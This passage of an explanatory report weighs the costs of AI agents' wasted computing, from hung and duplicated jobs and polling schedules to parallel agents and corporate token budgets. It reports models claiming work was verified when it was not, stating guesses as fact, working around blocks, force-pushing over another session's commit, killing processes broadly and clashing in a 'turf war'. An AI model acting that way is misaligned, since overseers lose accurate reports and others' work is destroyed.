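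| Status message does not match the outcome | Symptom | 151 | 3.9% |
| Request to a service stalls or times out | Symptom | 124 | 3.2% |
| Task exceeds a time limit | Cause | 121 | 3.1% |
| Process started, tracked or stopped wrongly | Cause | 95 | 2.5% |
| Endless loop or recursion | Cause | 29 | 0.8% |

Each bug has one symptom and one cause, so the same report can appear in both halves of the table. Hanging commands and stalled requests together account for 340 bugs, or 8.8 percent. The study has no category for commands waiting for keyboard input or for buffered output, so its counts can't be used to rank the mechanisms.

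The results favour the view that the tools are at fault. Zhang and colleagues traced 37.3 percent of the bugs to integration and configuration errors and only 10 percent to the model's logic and behaviour. They also report that many failures came from hidden errors or missing feedback in earlier commands. They advise that tools should alert the model when its information about the system may be unreliable, so that it can pause, retry or ask.

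The 10 percent figure is probably too low. As the researchers point out, users tend to report failures that block their work but tolerate poor output from the model or correct it themselves. People also open reports in these repositories to get the software fixed, so software faults are overrepresented. Stalls that nobody notices go unreported. The researchers inferred each bug's location from the written report without reproducing the bug. The bugs date from 2025, and the tools have changed since then. The study gives good evidence that harnesses have many faults of this kind, but it does not measure how often agents encounter them, because a single report may describe a bug that affected one user or thousands.

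### The reply that the model fails to look

The argument that blocking commands keep an agent from noticing a stall applies only while the model is waiting for a command to return. When a job runs in the background, the agent can check it with one or two short commands. It can read the log twice, a minute apart, to see whether it has grown, or compare how much processor time the job has used at each point. If that figure rises from 410 to 465 seconds over the minute, the job is computing, and if it stays at 410, the job is idle. Neither test is conclusive, since an endless loop uses processor time without making progress and a slow download uses almost none while working properly. But if the agent never checks a background job, its failure to notice a stall is not the harness's fault.

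There is good evidence that models skip such checks. For the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic examined 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of the model. Claude searched the records using two prompts, one to find clear problems that seemed fixable and the other to find mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic grouped the results into clusters and published five examples, each with the size of its cluster.

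| Problem | Cases in 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reports work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Works around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignores an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invents key details it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In the example for the largest cluster, a user launched a change in a live system and asked the model to monitor it. After about six minutes, the model reported that the release looked healthy and that errors had not changed. It had searched for one type of error and found none. An hour later, it still found no reason to switch the change off. After the incident came to light, the model found that 77,000 errors of a second type had accumulated under different names while it was searching for the first.

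The model then put the number of affected requests at between 37,000 and 54,000, when the true figure was about a million. It had been counting a line that the system writes to its log when a request ends normally. Requests that hung until the user gave up, or until they hit a one-hour limit, never produced that line, so the count left them out.

Both sides can cite this case. A log that leaves out hung requests is a fault in the tools, and it might have misled a careful engineer for a while. The first mistake is harder to excuse, because the model had access to the logs and could have listed every type of error instead of searching for one. Anthropic describes the missing verification as requiring little effort and highly valuable. The case involves a live release with a person following along, rather than an agent waiting for its own frozen job. But the model treated the absence of one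 warning sign as evidence that all was well, and an agent that makes the same assumption about a quiet log will miss a hang.

Two other examples from the review involve checks that the model never made. After editing a reporting workflow, it told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end", although it had only inspected the code and simulated some of the permissions. The workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. In another session, the model reported that stored passwords could collide, but later acknowledged that it had never checked. The test session it had relied on turned out to contain no activity.

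The clearest counterexample to the view that the tools are to blame involves the earlier Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model told a user that a training run had finished after processing 100 percent of its target tokens. When the user doubted this, the model reread the figure and realised it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. The loss, a measure of prediction error in the model being trained, was also too high for a finished run. The harness had hidden nothing, since the evidence that the run was still going was already in the context.

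These cases are limited evidence. Anthropic chose the Mythos 5 examples partly for their severity, and it had a reason to look for failures because it used the examples to support its finding that the model cannot replace its researchers. The counts depend on what Claude flagged in its own records, and a stall that left no trace in the text would have been hard to flag. No example from either model shows an agent waiting for a hung process. That could mean such waits are rare at Anthropic, that its harness catches them, or that the search was not suited to finding them.

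Newer models still have the habit of not checking. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how complete its work is, and sometimes keeps trying actions that are not working. Anthropic considers these weaknesses milder than those of some earlier models but gives no examples or counts.

The two explanations therefore apply to different moments. During a blocking call without a timeout, whether anyone can notice a hang depends on the harness, although the model may have omitted the timeout. Once the model has a turn and a shell, it is at least partly at fault for missing a hang. None of these studies tested this directly by giving one model the same frozen jobs in several harnesses, some with clear reports about the process and some without.

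### The price of waiting

Checking a run more often catches a stall sooner, but every check resends the agent's context. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens of context and starts a background job that takes an hour. Checking every 30 seconds would send 12 million tokens over 120 requests, while checking every ten minutes would send 600,000 tokens over six.

At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, checking every ten minutes costs more than checking every 30 seconds, even though it uses a twentieth of the tokens. Checks 30 seconds apart keep the cache from expiring, so each one rereads the context for 2 cents, or 40 cents over ten minutes. With ten minutes between checks, the five-minute cache expires and each check has to rebuild it for 50 cents. The table compares these schedules with two others, counting only the original context.

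| Schedule | Requests | Tokens resent | Price per request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 seconds | 120 | 12 million | $0.02 | $2.40 |
| Every 4 minutes | 15 | 1.5 million | $0.02 | $0.30 |
| Every 10 minutes | 6 | 0.6 million | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| One wake-up when the job exits | 1 | 0.1 million | $0.50 | $0.50 |

For a job of this length, checking every four minutes is cheaper than a single wake-up, because it keeps the cache from expiring. Rebuilding the cache costs as much as 25 cached reads, which cover 100 minutes at four-minute intervals. For jobs longer than that, the single wake-up is cheaper.

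The checks also add text. If each one adds 200 tokens, half of them written by the model, checking every 30 seconds costs about $3.05 in total, and checking every ten minutes costs about $3.03. The other two schedules barely change. Without any cache, frequent checking would be much more expensive, because its 12 million tokens would cost $48 as fresh input to Opus 5.5, and $120 at the launch price of Claude Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!* (2026) gives as $10 per million input tokens.

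Tokens are only part of the cost, because a machine may sit idle between the end of the job and the next check. If the job can end at any moment, the average delay is half the interval. On a machine that rents for $24 an hour, or 40 cents a minute, an agent that checks every *t* minutes, with *t* below five, pays on average

cost in dollars = 0.02 × 60/*t* + 0.40 × *t*/2.

The first term is the price of the checks over an hour, and the second is the price of the idle machine. The total is lowest, at 98 cents, when the checks are about two and a half minutes apart. Checking every 30 seconds costs $2.50, and checking every ten minutes costs $5.00 because each check also has to rebuild the cache. Waking the agent when the run exits costs 50 cents, and the machine doesn't sit idle.

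All of these figures apply only if the job ends. If it hangs, a harness that wakes the agent only on exit never wakes it, and the machine costs $192 over an eight-hour night. Frequent checks help only if the agent recognises the hang. If it sees an unchanged log and decides to wait longer, the checks add to the cost of the idle machine. The harness can limit the loss by waking the agent when the job exits or after a set time, whichever comes first. For a job that should take an hour, a 90-minute limit would cut the cost of the hang from $192 to $36.50, including 50 cents for the wake-up, if the agent then stops the job.

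## The dispute over parallel work: overlapping jobs and too many agents

When an agent's wait for a job times out, the job may have hung, and the agent has to check whether it is dead. If the agent wrongly assumes that it is and starts a replacement, two copies run at once. Critics of parallel work see the same problem on a larger scale when several agents share a project and repeat or overwrite each other's work, or compete for the same machine. Supporters reply that independent parts of a project finish sooner when run in parallel, and that several agents can search more material than fits in one context.

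### How one job becomes three

An agent might start a six-hour training job as a blocking command with a ten-minute timeout. After ten minutes, the harness ends the job's shell and returns an error to the model. Ending a shell does not always end the programs it started, so the training script may keep running as an orphaned process that the harness no longer tracks.

The error is ambiguous. The job may never have started, may still be running, or may have finished but the reply got lost. A model that treats the error as a failure launches the script again, this time in the background. Each attempt can add another process, because starting a training job is not idempotent, which means that doing it twice has a different effect from doing it once. Retrying is sensible for the many commands that are idempotent, such as reading a file.

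Some hours later, the agent's other work fills the context and the harness compacts the history. If the new summary mentions a training run but omits its process number and log location, the agent loses track of the second copy too. It looks for results in the folder where it expects them, finds nothing and starts a third copy.

Delegation can create duplicate jobs even when nothing times out. A parent agent might assign one subagent to test whether a new training method helps and another to find out why accuracy has dropped. Both have good reason to start by running the original version for comparison. Neither they nor the parent can see the overlap, so the same job runs twice.

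In most of these cases, one command that lists the running processes would reveal the earlier copy. An agent that skips this check is partly at fault, just as it is when it fails to look at a quiet log. But the list covers only one machine, and on a cluster the earlier copy may be running on another.

### What the copies cost

Suppose all three copies start together on one graphics card, and each would take six hours alone. If the card divides its time equally, each copy runs at a third of its normal speed, and all of them finish after

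3 × 6 = 18 hours.

A single copy would have finished after six hours. At the $24 an hour used earlier, the duplicates add 12 hours of delay and $288 in rent. Starting the copies an hour apart hardly helps, because the original then finishes after 15.5 hours and the last copy still finishes after 18.

The slowdown can also lead to more duplicates. An agent that expects the job to take six hours will find it unfinished at hour eight and may decide that it has hung and start a fourth copy, which would cut each copy's share of the card from a third to a quarter. If the agent instead discovers the three copies at hour three, when each has done one hour's worth of work, it can stop two and let the third finish at hour eight.

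Real cards don't divide their time so neatly. If a job leaves the card idle while loading data, other copies can use the gaps, and all three finish in less than 18 hours. Copies can also compete for resources other than processing time, such as memory. If the card lacks the memory for three copies, at least one will probably crash, which may be the least wasteful outcome because it produces an error.

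| Shared resource | Effect of a second copy | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Processor or graphics card | Both copies slow down | A long run with no error |
| Network port | The new server can't start, and tests may reach the old one | An "address in use" error, or results from old code |
| Database | One copy changes or locks records that the other needs | Failures unrelated to the code, or an apparent hang |
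| Code branch | Each copy pushes changes that the other lacks | A rejected push, unless the agent forces it |

### Collisions on record

There is little direct evidence of agents launching the same job twice. A user report on Google's developer forum, *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, describes conditions that would encourage it. The user was running Antigravity, Google's coding environment for agents, on a four-core Intel MacBook. After the agent ran a test suite and the tests printed a final result such as "49 passed in 10.45s", Antigravity still showed the task as running, and the stop buttons did nothing.

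Meanwhile, processes named "log" kept using the processor. When several tasks got stuck, these processes piled up and took nearly all the remaining capacity, until the user ended them by hand. The user warns that an agent may launch replacements because earlier tasks still appear active, but does not report seeing this happen.

The problem occurred with two Gemini models and Claude Opus 4.6, but not when the user ran the same kind of command in an ordinary terminal. This suggests that the fault is in Antigravity rather than in any one model. However, the evidence is one user's account of one machine, and the user had not yet collected the diagnostic files that could identify the faulty component.

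Anthropic's reports on its own models describe collisions between agents but contain little about agents starting the same job twice. The system card for Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) summarises nine sessions of everyday work, none of which involves a duplicate launch. Anthropic names excessive self-checking and over-engineering as the weaknesses of Opus 5 on long biology tasks.

Two of the nine Mythos 5 sessions do show the risks of sharing. In the one mentioned at the start, an engineer had asked the model to run a script that translated safety test prompts into six languages, and the model force-pushed its changes over a parallel session's commit. Git normally rejects a push when the shared branch contains commits that the sender lacks. A forced push overrides that protection and can remove the other session's work from the branch. Anthropic calls the action potentially destructive but does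 not report whether any work was lost.

The other is the session in which the model ended its own shell with `pkill` while testing how well four versions of a model could write long fiction in a user's style. A pattern broad enough to match the agent's own shell could also match another agent's job, so cleaning up duplicates this way can do more damage than leaving them alone.

Anthropic chose these sessions because their value to the user was close to the median, so such collisions are not confined to unusually bad runs, but four sessions chosen this way are too few to show how often they happen. While monitoring early internal use, Anthropic also found at least one "multiagent turf war", in which parallel agents that shared resources used aggressive tactics against each other while solving their assigned maths problems.

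### One broken assumption, many investigations

The programmer Christopher Meiklejohn describes the drawbacks more fully in *The Test Suite Was the Incident*. Agents had written nearly all of his social app for live-music fans, including its tests. One night he had about a dozen pull requests, or proposed changes, in progress at once, with Codex doing most of the work. GitHub tested each change by building the app and a fresh database, then running the browser tests in eight parallel groups.

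Many changes failed their tests for reasons unrelated to their content. Half of the test suite used the same fictional user. When one test marked this user as attending a show, another test failed because it required the show to have exactly one attendee. Later, a change to the song database broke the shared file that filled it with test data, and several pull requests failed at once. For each failure, an agent read the logs, patched the visible symptom and ran the tests again.

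| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Test runs | 168 |
| Failed runs | 49 |
| Cancelled runs | 10 |
| Machine time | 195.4 hours |
| Test allowance used | about $180 |
| Share of that for failed and cancelled runs | about $60 |
| Agent tokens wasted (estimate) | 1.7 to 2.5 million |

The $60 is a third of the $180, allocated to failed and cancelled runs because they used a third of the machine time. Meiklejohn argues that most of the $180 was wasted, because many successful runs were needed only to repeat tests after a repair. That is plausible, but he does not separate those runs from the ones the new features would have needed anyway. The token figure is also his estimate, because his records do not link agent use to individual failures.

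In this account, agents on different branches duplicated work by investigating the same fault, though none launched a job twice by mistake. If the changes had gone through one at a time, the first repair could have reached the others before they failed. Running them in parallel multiplied the work caused by a defect in the shared test data. Earlier agents had created the defect, and Meiklejohn says it was his job to prevent it.

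### What parallel agents gain

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) makes the best-known case for parallel agents. It describes a lead agent that plans a search and assigns parts of it to subagents. With Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, the system did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found them by dividing up the work, while the single agent failed after a series of slow searches. Running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent.

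The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. This suggests that a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the averages may cover questions of different difficulty. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, since the comparison did not hold token use equal.

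Early versions also wasted a lot of effort by starting as many as 50 subagents for simple questions and searching endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic responded with more detailed assignments and with rules, such as using one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding. It also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

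Separate contexts can save money when the work splits into independent parts. Total input grows quadratically with the number of rounds, so four short runs can use fewer tokens than one long one. The table below uses the prices and assumptions from the earlier 40-round example and excludes the parent agent's cost.

| Arrangement | Total rounds | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 80 rounds | 80 | 16.2 million | $5.96 |
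| Four agents, 20 rounds each | 80 | 4.2 million | $3.56 |
| Four agents, 30 rounds each | 120 | 9.3 million | $5.94 |
| Four agents, 40 rounds each | 160 | 16.4 million | $8.72 |

If the work splits perfectly, the team costs 40 percent less than the single agent and finishes in a quarter of the time. But subagents often have to read the same files and learn the same facts before they can begin. In this example, the saving disappears once that overlap raises the total number of rounds by half. If the overlap doubles the total, the team costs 46 percent more but still finishes in half the time.

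### One agent against several on the same budget

A test must give a single agent and a team the same budget to separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of using more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. They gave both sides the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning, and did not count prompts or final answers. They used four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families.

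Their argument for expecting the single agent to win comes from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that team members write from *C*. The data processing inequality states that

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can lose a clue from the original text but cannot add one. Anyone who has *C* could also write the same messages and answer from them, so the lowest possible error rate with *C* is never higher than with *M*.

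The theorem assumes a reader that makes perfect use of *C*, and real models do not. It also requires the messages to come from *C* alone. A subagent that opens new web pages adds information the lead agent did not have, so the inequality does not apply to cases like Anthropic's search for board members.

In the experiment, the single agent did worse only at the smallest budget, which was too small for either side to reason usefully. The table gives the average accuracy across all models and both question sets. The sequential team solved the question in steps and passed messages along. In the debate team, two agents answered and then criticised each other.

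| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent's lead over the debate team shrinks to less than a percentage point at larger budgets, so these results support the claim that teams add little more strongly than the claim that they do harm. The single agent also used less of its token budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for the standard single agent and 45.5 percent for one prompted to think longer.

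When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, the sequential team clearly beat the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences was not enough to put the team ahead. This supports using several agents when one cannot separate good information from bad, but it gives less support to dividing the work just because the context is long.

An analysis of the answers suggests why teams sometimes help and sometimes hurt. On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 right that the sequential team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, so it sometimes found an answer the single agent had missed and sometimes strayed from the question. The test used 2025 models without tools, so it does not show whether current coding agents would do better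 alone or in teams on a large project.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which covers work with tools, found that whether teams of agents outperformed a single agent depended on the task. With fixed computing budgets, teams with a central coordinator did better at structured financial reasoning, and decentralised teams did 9.2 percent better at navigating websites. On planning tasks where each step had to respect earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. Coordination overhead also hurt performance on tasks that involved many tools.

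The same study found that extra agents reduced performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45 percent. If that pattern holds, teams of agents will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. However, the threshold comes from a statistical fit to older models and may not hold for newer ones.

### Where a team's tokens go

Agents working in a team use tokens to talk to each other and check each other's work. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) measured token use in 30 small software projects in ChatDev, a program that simulates a software company with agents as programmers, reviewers and testers. Every agent ran on GPT-5. Code review, in which a programmer agent and a reviewer agent pass the code back and forth, took 59.4 percent of the tokens on average. Writing the first version took 8.6 percent and design 2.4 percent.

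Salim and colleagues attribute much of this to a "communication tax", because 53.9 percent of all tokens were input. That share does not show that teamwork uses extra tokens, since input made up more than 99 percent of the tokens in the earlier example of a single agent working for 40 rounds. The researchers did not compare ChatDev with a single agent or measure how much the reviews improved the programs. ChatDev's agents also take turns, so the study is about conversation between agents rather than parallel work. It does show that a token budget based only on writing code would leave out most of the tokens used.

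The number of agents matters too. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications with a version of the Kimi K2 model. The title refers to Fred Brooks's argument that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need to communicate, or 28 pairs for eight agents and 496 for 32.

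Wu and colleagues found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, and they describe this as the efficient size. But a customer pays for the whole team's tokens. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 400,000 between them, the bill quadruples even though use per agent halves. In the experiment, total use kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. The measure also leaves out quality and speed, as the researchers acknowledge.

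They then tested a more structured team, in which a coordinator assigns the roles and most messages pass through it. This team produced work of competitive quality with about as many tokens as other multi-agent systems, but it took longer, which is a serious drawback because saving time is one of the main reasons to use several agents.

### When parallel work pays

The parts have to be independent. If two hours of a ten-hour project must happen in order and four agents can share the other eight, the project takes

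2 + 8/4 = 4 hours.

If combining the results took an hour, the total would rise to five hours. Even an unlimited number of agents could not bring it below two. A search of many unrelated sources is easy to split among agents, but a plan in which each decision depends on the last one can hardly be split at all.

The agents also need separate resources. Three different six-hour experiments on three rented graphics cards finish in six hours and cost $432. Running them one after another on a single card costs the same but takes 18 hours. Running all three at once on one card also costs $432, but the first result arrives at hour 18 instead of hour six. Similarly, coding agents each need their own branch, database and port. Separate branches were not enough for Meiklejohn, because all the branches relied on the same test data.

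Finally, the time saved has to be worth more than the extra computing. In the example where four agents do twice as many rounds in total, the team costs $2.76 more than the single agent and finishes 40 rounds sooner. If each round takes a minute, the team is worth using when the time saved is worth more than $4.14 an hour. An engineer's time spent waiting for the result is easily worth that, provided that combining and reviewing four sets of changes doesn't use up the 40 minutes. Finishing sooner is worth nothing if the work runs overnight and nobody needs it before morning.

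## The view that the spender decides: bills, budgets and what waste is worth

It makes sense to weigh the cost of computing against the value of people's time when judging agent waste in general, and doing so leads to two opposed views. One is that waste persists because organisations set no limits and reward heavy use. The other is that much of the spending is justified, since tokens keep getting cheaper, staff time costs far more, and thorough work has value.

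### Spending without a limit

An accounting agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to another program or online service). The loop also disrupted live business transactions.

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in a global financial-services provider's accounting ledger. It encountered a corrupted null value, a database entry that normally marks missing data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, and each attempt added to the bill.

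Both accounts trace the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm. Drawing on what Mandiant and Google's threat-intelligence group observed in the field, the report mainly covers how attackers use AI, what security tests reveal and how companies can defend themselves. The accounting agent is unusual among these cases because nobody attacked it. Outsiders cannot check the bill because the financial firm is unnamed, and a collection of notable cases cannot show how often such loops occur.

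The figures work out to about $3.33 a call and more than four calls a second. An agent that waits for a large model's reply before each action could hardly keep up that pace, so this one probably made calls in parallel or in batches. Some of the charges may also have come from services other than the model.

Churchill blames the lack of a spending limit. Charges grew by more than $800 a minute, so a hard limit of $1,000 would have ended the loop in little over a minute, while a daily cost report would have arrived after the money was gone. The missing limit explains the size of the bill, but a limit would not have repaired the formatting tool or made the agent ask for help. The company had also let the agent write to its billing databases, which Churchill argues is why the loop could disrupt transactions as well as waste money.

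In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, was surprised at dinner to see that his weekend coding session had cost $1,000. Jenkins had set his account to buy another $1,000 of credit whenever the balance ran out. Despite the headline, he describes only some of the money as wasted. He blames both the agent's mistakes and his own habit of approving one suggestion after another until the project had gone in a direction he didn't want. Many of his employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he has no limit and ranks near the top of the company's internal leaderboard for AI spending.

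Jenkins has since adopted a tool that makes the model answer in short, blunt sentences, which he estimates cuts token use by 70 percent. That may be true of a conversation, but the model's output was a small part of the bill in the earlier 40-round coding run. Cutting that output by 70 percent would lower the total by 19 percent, from $2.18 to about $1.78, even including the savings from a shorter history.

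According to Mint, Uber said in April 2026 that it had spent its annual AI budget in four months. Its agents may have wasted money, or Uber may have underestimated how much useful work they would do. Mint reports that the company has since limited employees to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool. That cap is generous, since at $2.18 each it pays for almost 690 of the 40-round runs, or about 33 every working day. It limits the damage from a runaway loop but gives an engineer little reason to avoid an ordinary wasteful run.

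Other companies encouraged heavy use. Meta and Amazon had internal leaderboards of employees' AI use, and Meta's gave top users titles such as "Token Legend". Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards, Mint reports.

A ranking by tokens rewards inefficient habits because agents resend their history. A single run of 80 rounds uses 16.2 million input tokens, while two runs of 40 rounds use 8.2 million in total. An employee who does all 80 rounds in one session would therefore score almost twice as high as one who splits them evenly between two. Mint names such incentives as one reason for the boom in AI spending but does not estimate how much of the boom they caused.

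Domino Data Lab, a software company, has tried to tie its token limits to value. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* reports that when Chris Talevi joined as head of security in 2026, there were no limits, and some employees were running up exorbitant bills while others didn't know where to start. He and the chief financial officer drew up an annual budget and divided it into monthly token allowances based on how much value they expect each employee to add. IT Brew gives no figures for any savings.

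### The case that the money is well spent

Eric Glyman, co-chief executive of the corporate card company Ramp, thinks flat token budgets are misguided. In an interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026), he says he would gladly give more money to someone who spends $1,000 to make $10,000, but would question $1,000 spent on weekly preparation that has no value. On this view, nobody can tell whether a bill is wasteful without knowing what the money bought.

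Ramp's data on what its customers pay for AI show spending growth slowing sharply in late 2026. The first three figures below come from UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The fourth is from Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Change in token spending |
|---|---|
| July, compared with June | +42% |
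| August and September together | +1.5% |
| 23 September to 23 October | +8.9% |
| October, compared with September | +1.65% |

The last two periods overlap, so their increases can't be added together. Token use kept growing even while spending was flat, because the average price fell. Inc. Russia reports that Ramp's average price per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March to $0.68 on 9 September, a fall of 41 percent. Freedom Bunker gives a further fall of 21 percent alongside October's small rise in spending. If both October figures use September as the baseline, customers bought about 29 percent more tokens for 1.65 percent more money:

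1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29.

In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the slowdown mainly to price cuts for frontier models, the most capable ones available, and partly to improvements in the efficiency and quality of other models. He rejects the common advice that companies don't need frontier models for simple tasks. He told IT Brew that customers are still buying these models, but that they are getting very cheap. In September, for instance, OpenAI halved its API prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If he is right, a wasted token costs less every few months, and companies gain less from matching each task to the cheapest adequate model.

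Besides price cuts, part of the slowdown may come from the limits that critics of loose budgets recommend. In September, Inc. Russia reported that Ramp's customers were increasingly choosing cheaper models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and the Claude Sonnet family, over flagship ones. According to UA.News, businesses had also set budget limits for employees and stopped using expensive models for lengthy tasks. Ramp itself bars frontier models from some jobs that run overnight in a loop, such as preparing a daily news briefing.

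The average price per token can also fall when no model gets cheaper, because cheap cache reads make up a larger share of longer runs. At fixed Opus 5.5 prices, the average is 53 cents per million tokens for the 40-round run and 37 cents for the 80-round run, a drop of 31 percent, while the bill nearly triples. Ramp's average of 68 cents is far below the $4 price of fresh input on Opus 5.5, so it probably includes cache reads. Some of the decline in Ramp's average may reflect longer agent runs, whether or not the extra rounds were useful.

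Kharazian reports that 1 percent of firms account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In September the top 1 percent spent $9,568 per employee, 3.1 percent less than in July, while UA.News puts the median company at $12 to $15. Kharazian warns that the figure for the top group is volatile and that Ramp has revised it. Ramp's customers include many technology companies. Ramp also has a commercial interest in the subject, since in July it launched a product for tracking and limiting AI spending (Ramp, 2026).

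Mint reported earlier in the year that AI companies were subsidising their services and would eventually have to charge more. Prices have fallen since then, but if they are still below cost, customers' bills understate the resources their agents use.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose an agent's extra work costs *C* dollars in tokens, saves *m* minutes of staff time and adds *r* minutes of review. If a minute of staff time costs *w* dollars, the extra work pays when

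*w* × (*m* − *r*) > *C*, or equivalently *m* > *C*/*w* + *r*.

Extending the earlier run from 40 rounds to 80 raises its cost from $2.18 to $5.96, so *C* is $3.78. If an engineer costs the employer $90 an hour, or $1.50 a minute, and the longer run needs no extra review, it pays for itself by saving

3.78 ÷ 1.50 ≈ 2.5 minutes.

Extra checking can be worth the money even if it usually finds nothing. If a missed bug would take two hours to sort out, at a cost of $180, the 40 additional rounds break even when they catch one such bug in every 48 runs. But the second verification step that Anthropic advises Opus 5 users to delete doesn't improve the results, so it is waste however little it costs.

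Review time can turn a saving into a loss. The inflated age check shown earlier leaves a reviewer with six decisions, compared with one for the short fix. At two minutes a decision, review takes 12 minutes instead of two. If the engineer could have fixed the bug by hand in ten minutes, the short fix saves eight minutes, worth $12, while the inflated one loses two minutes, worth $3. The token costs differ by less than a cent, so the loss would not be visible on the bill.

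Adding the same ten minutes of review to the 80-round run raises its break-even point from 2.5 minutes to 12.5. The table shows the same calculation for a lower wage and for half the token price.

| Staff cost and token prices | Minutes to save, no extra review | Minutes to save, ten extra minutes of review |
|---|---|---|
| $90 an hour, current prices | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| $90 an hour, half prices | 1.3 | 11.3 |
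| $15 an hour, current prices | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| $15 an hour, half prices | 7.6 | 17.6 |

At a wage of $90 an hour, cheaper tokens halve the break-even point if nobody has to review the extra work, but lower it by only a tenth if somebody does. Kharazian's point about falling prices therefore matters most for work with a short, easily checked result, such as a search for one fact, and much less for a large code change. The wage also matters. Mint observes that the heaviest users' AI bills are low compared with the cost of a developer in San Francisco but high compared with the cost of one in Delhi.

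The $90 rate also gives a rough idea of how much staff time the bills described above would have to replace.

| Spending | Amount | Staff time of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| Median Ramp customer, per employee per month | $12–15 | 8–10 minutes |
| Jenkins's weekend | $1,000 | 11 hours |
| Uber's monthly cap for one tool | $1,500 | 17 hours |
| Top 1 percent of Ramp customers, per employee per month | $9,568 | 106 hours |
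| The accounting agent's loop | $50,000 | 556 hours |

An executive who builds software over a weekend could well save 11 hours, so Jenkins may have got his money's worth despite some waste. Uber's cap also looks easy to justify for an engineer who uses agents every day. But the heaviest spenders need their agents to save the equivalent of about 13 working days per employee each month. That is conceivable at a company where agents write most of the product, but payment data doesn't show whether it happens. The accounting agent's bill can't be justified this way, because its loop disrupted the business the agent was supposed to help.

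### What the bills leave out

A token bill would leave out the $192 for the hung job in the earlier example, and a cloud bill would list it among the charges for useful work. A company that owns its machines might not notice the cost. The accounting agent's $50,000 in cloud charges also excludes whatever the firm lost through disrupted transactions.

Ramp's evidence on unattended work has the same gap. Its economists reasoned that if agents were increasingly working on their own, a growing share of token use would fall on weekends. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share instead fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3 percent. The economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work during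 working hours. Runaway weekend loops are therefore unlikely to account for much of the token spending, but these figures would not show a job that froze on Friday evening.

The bill also leaves out delay, whose cost depends on whether anyone is waiting. Glyman says that Ramp is happy for its background coding agent to take 10 percent longer in return for a 50 percent lower price. For an 80-round run at a minute a round, that would save $2.98 and add eight minutes. This is worthwhile if waiting costs less than about $22 an hour, so it makes sense for a background job. If an engineer whose time costs $90 an hour sat waiting, the extra eight minutes would cost $12, about four times the saving on tokens.

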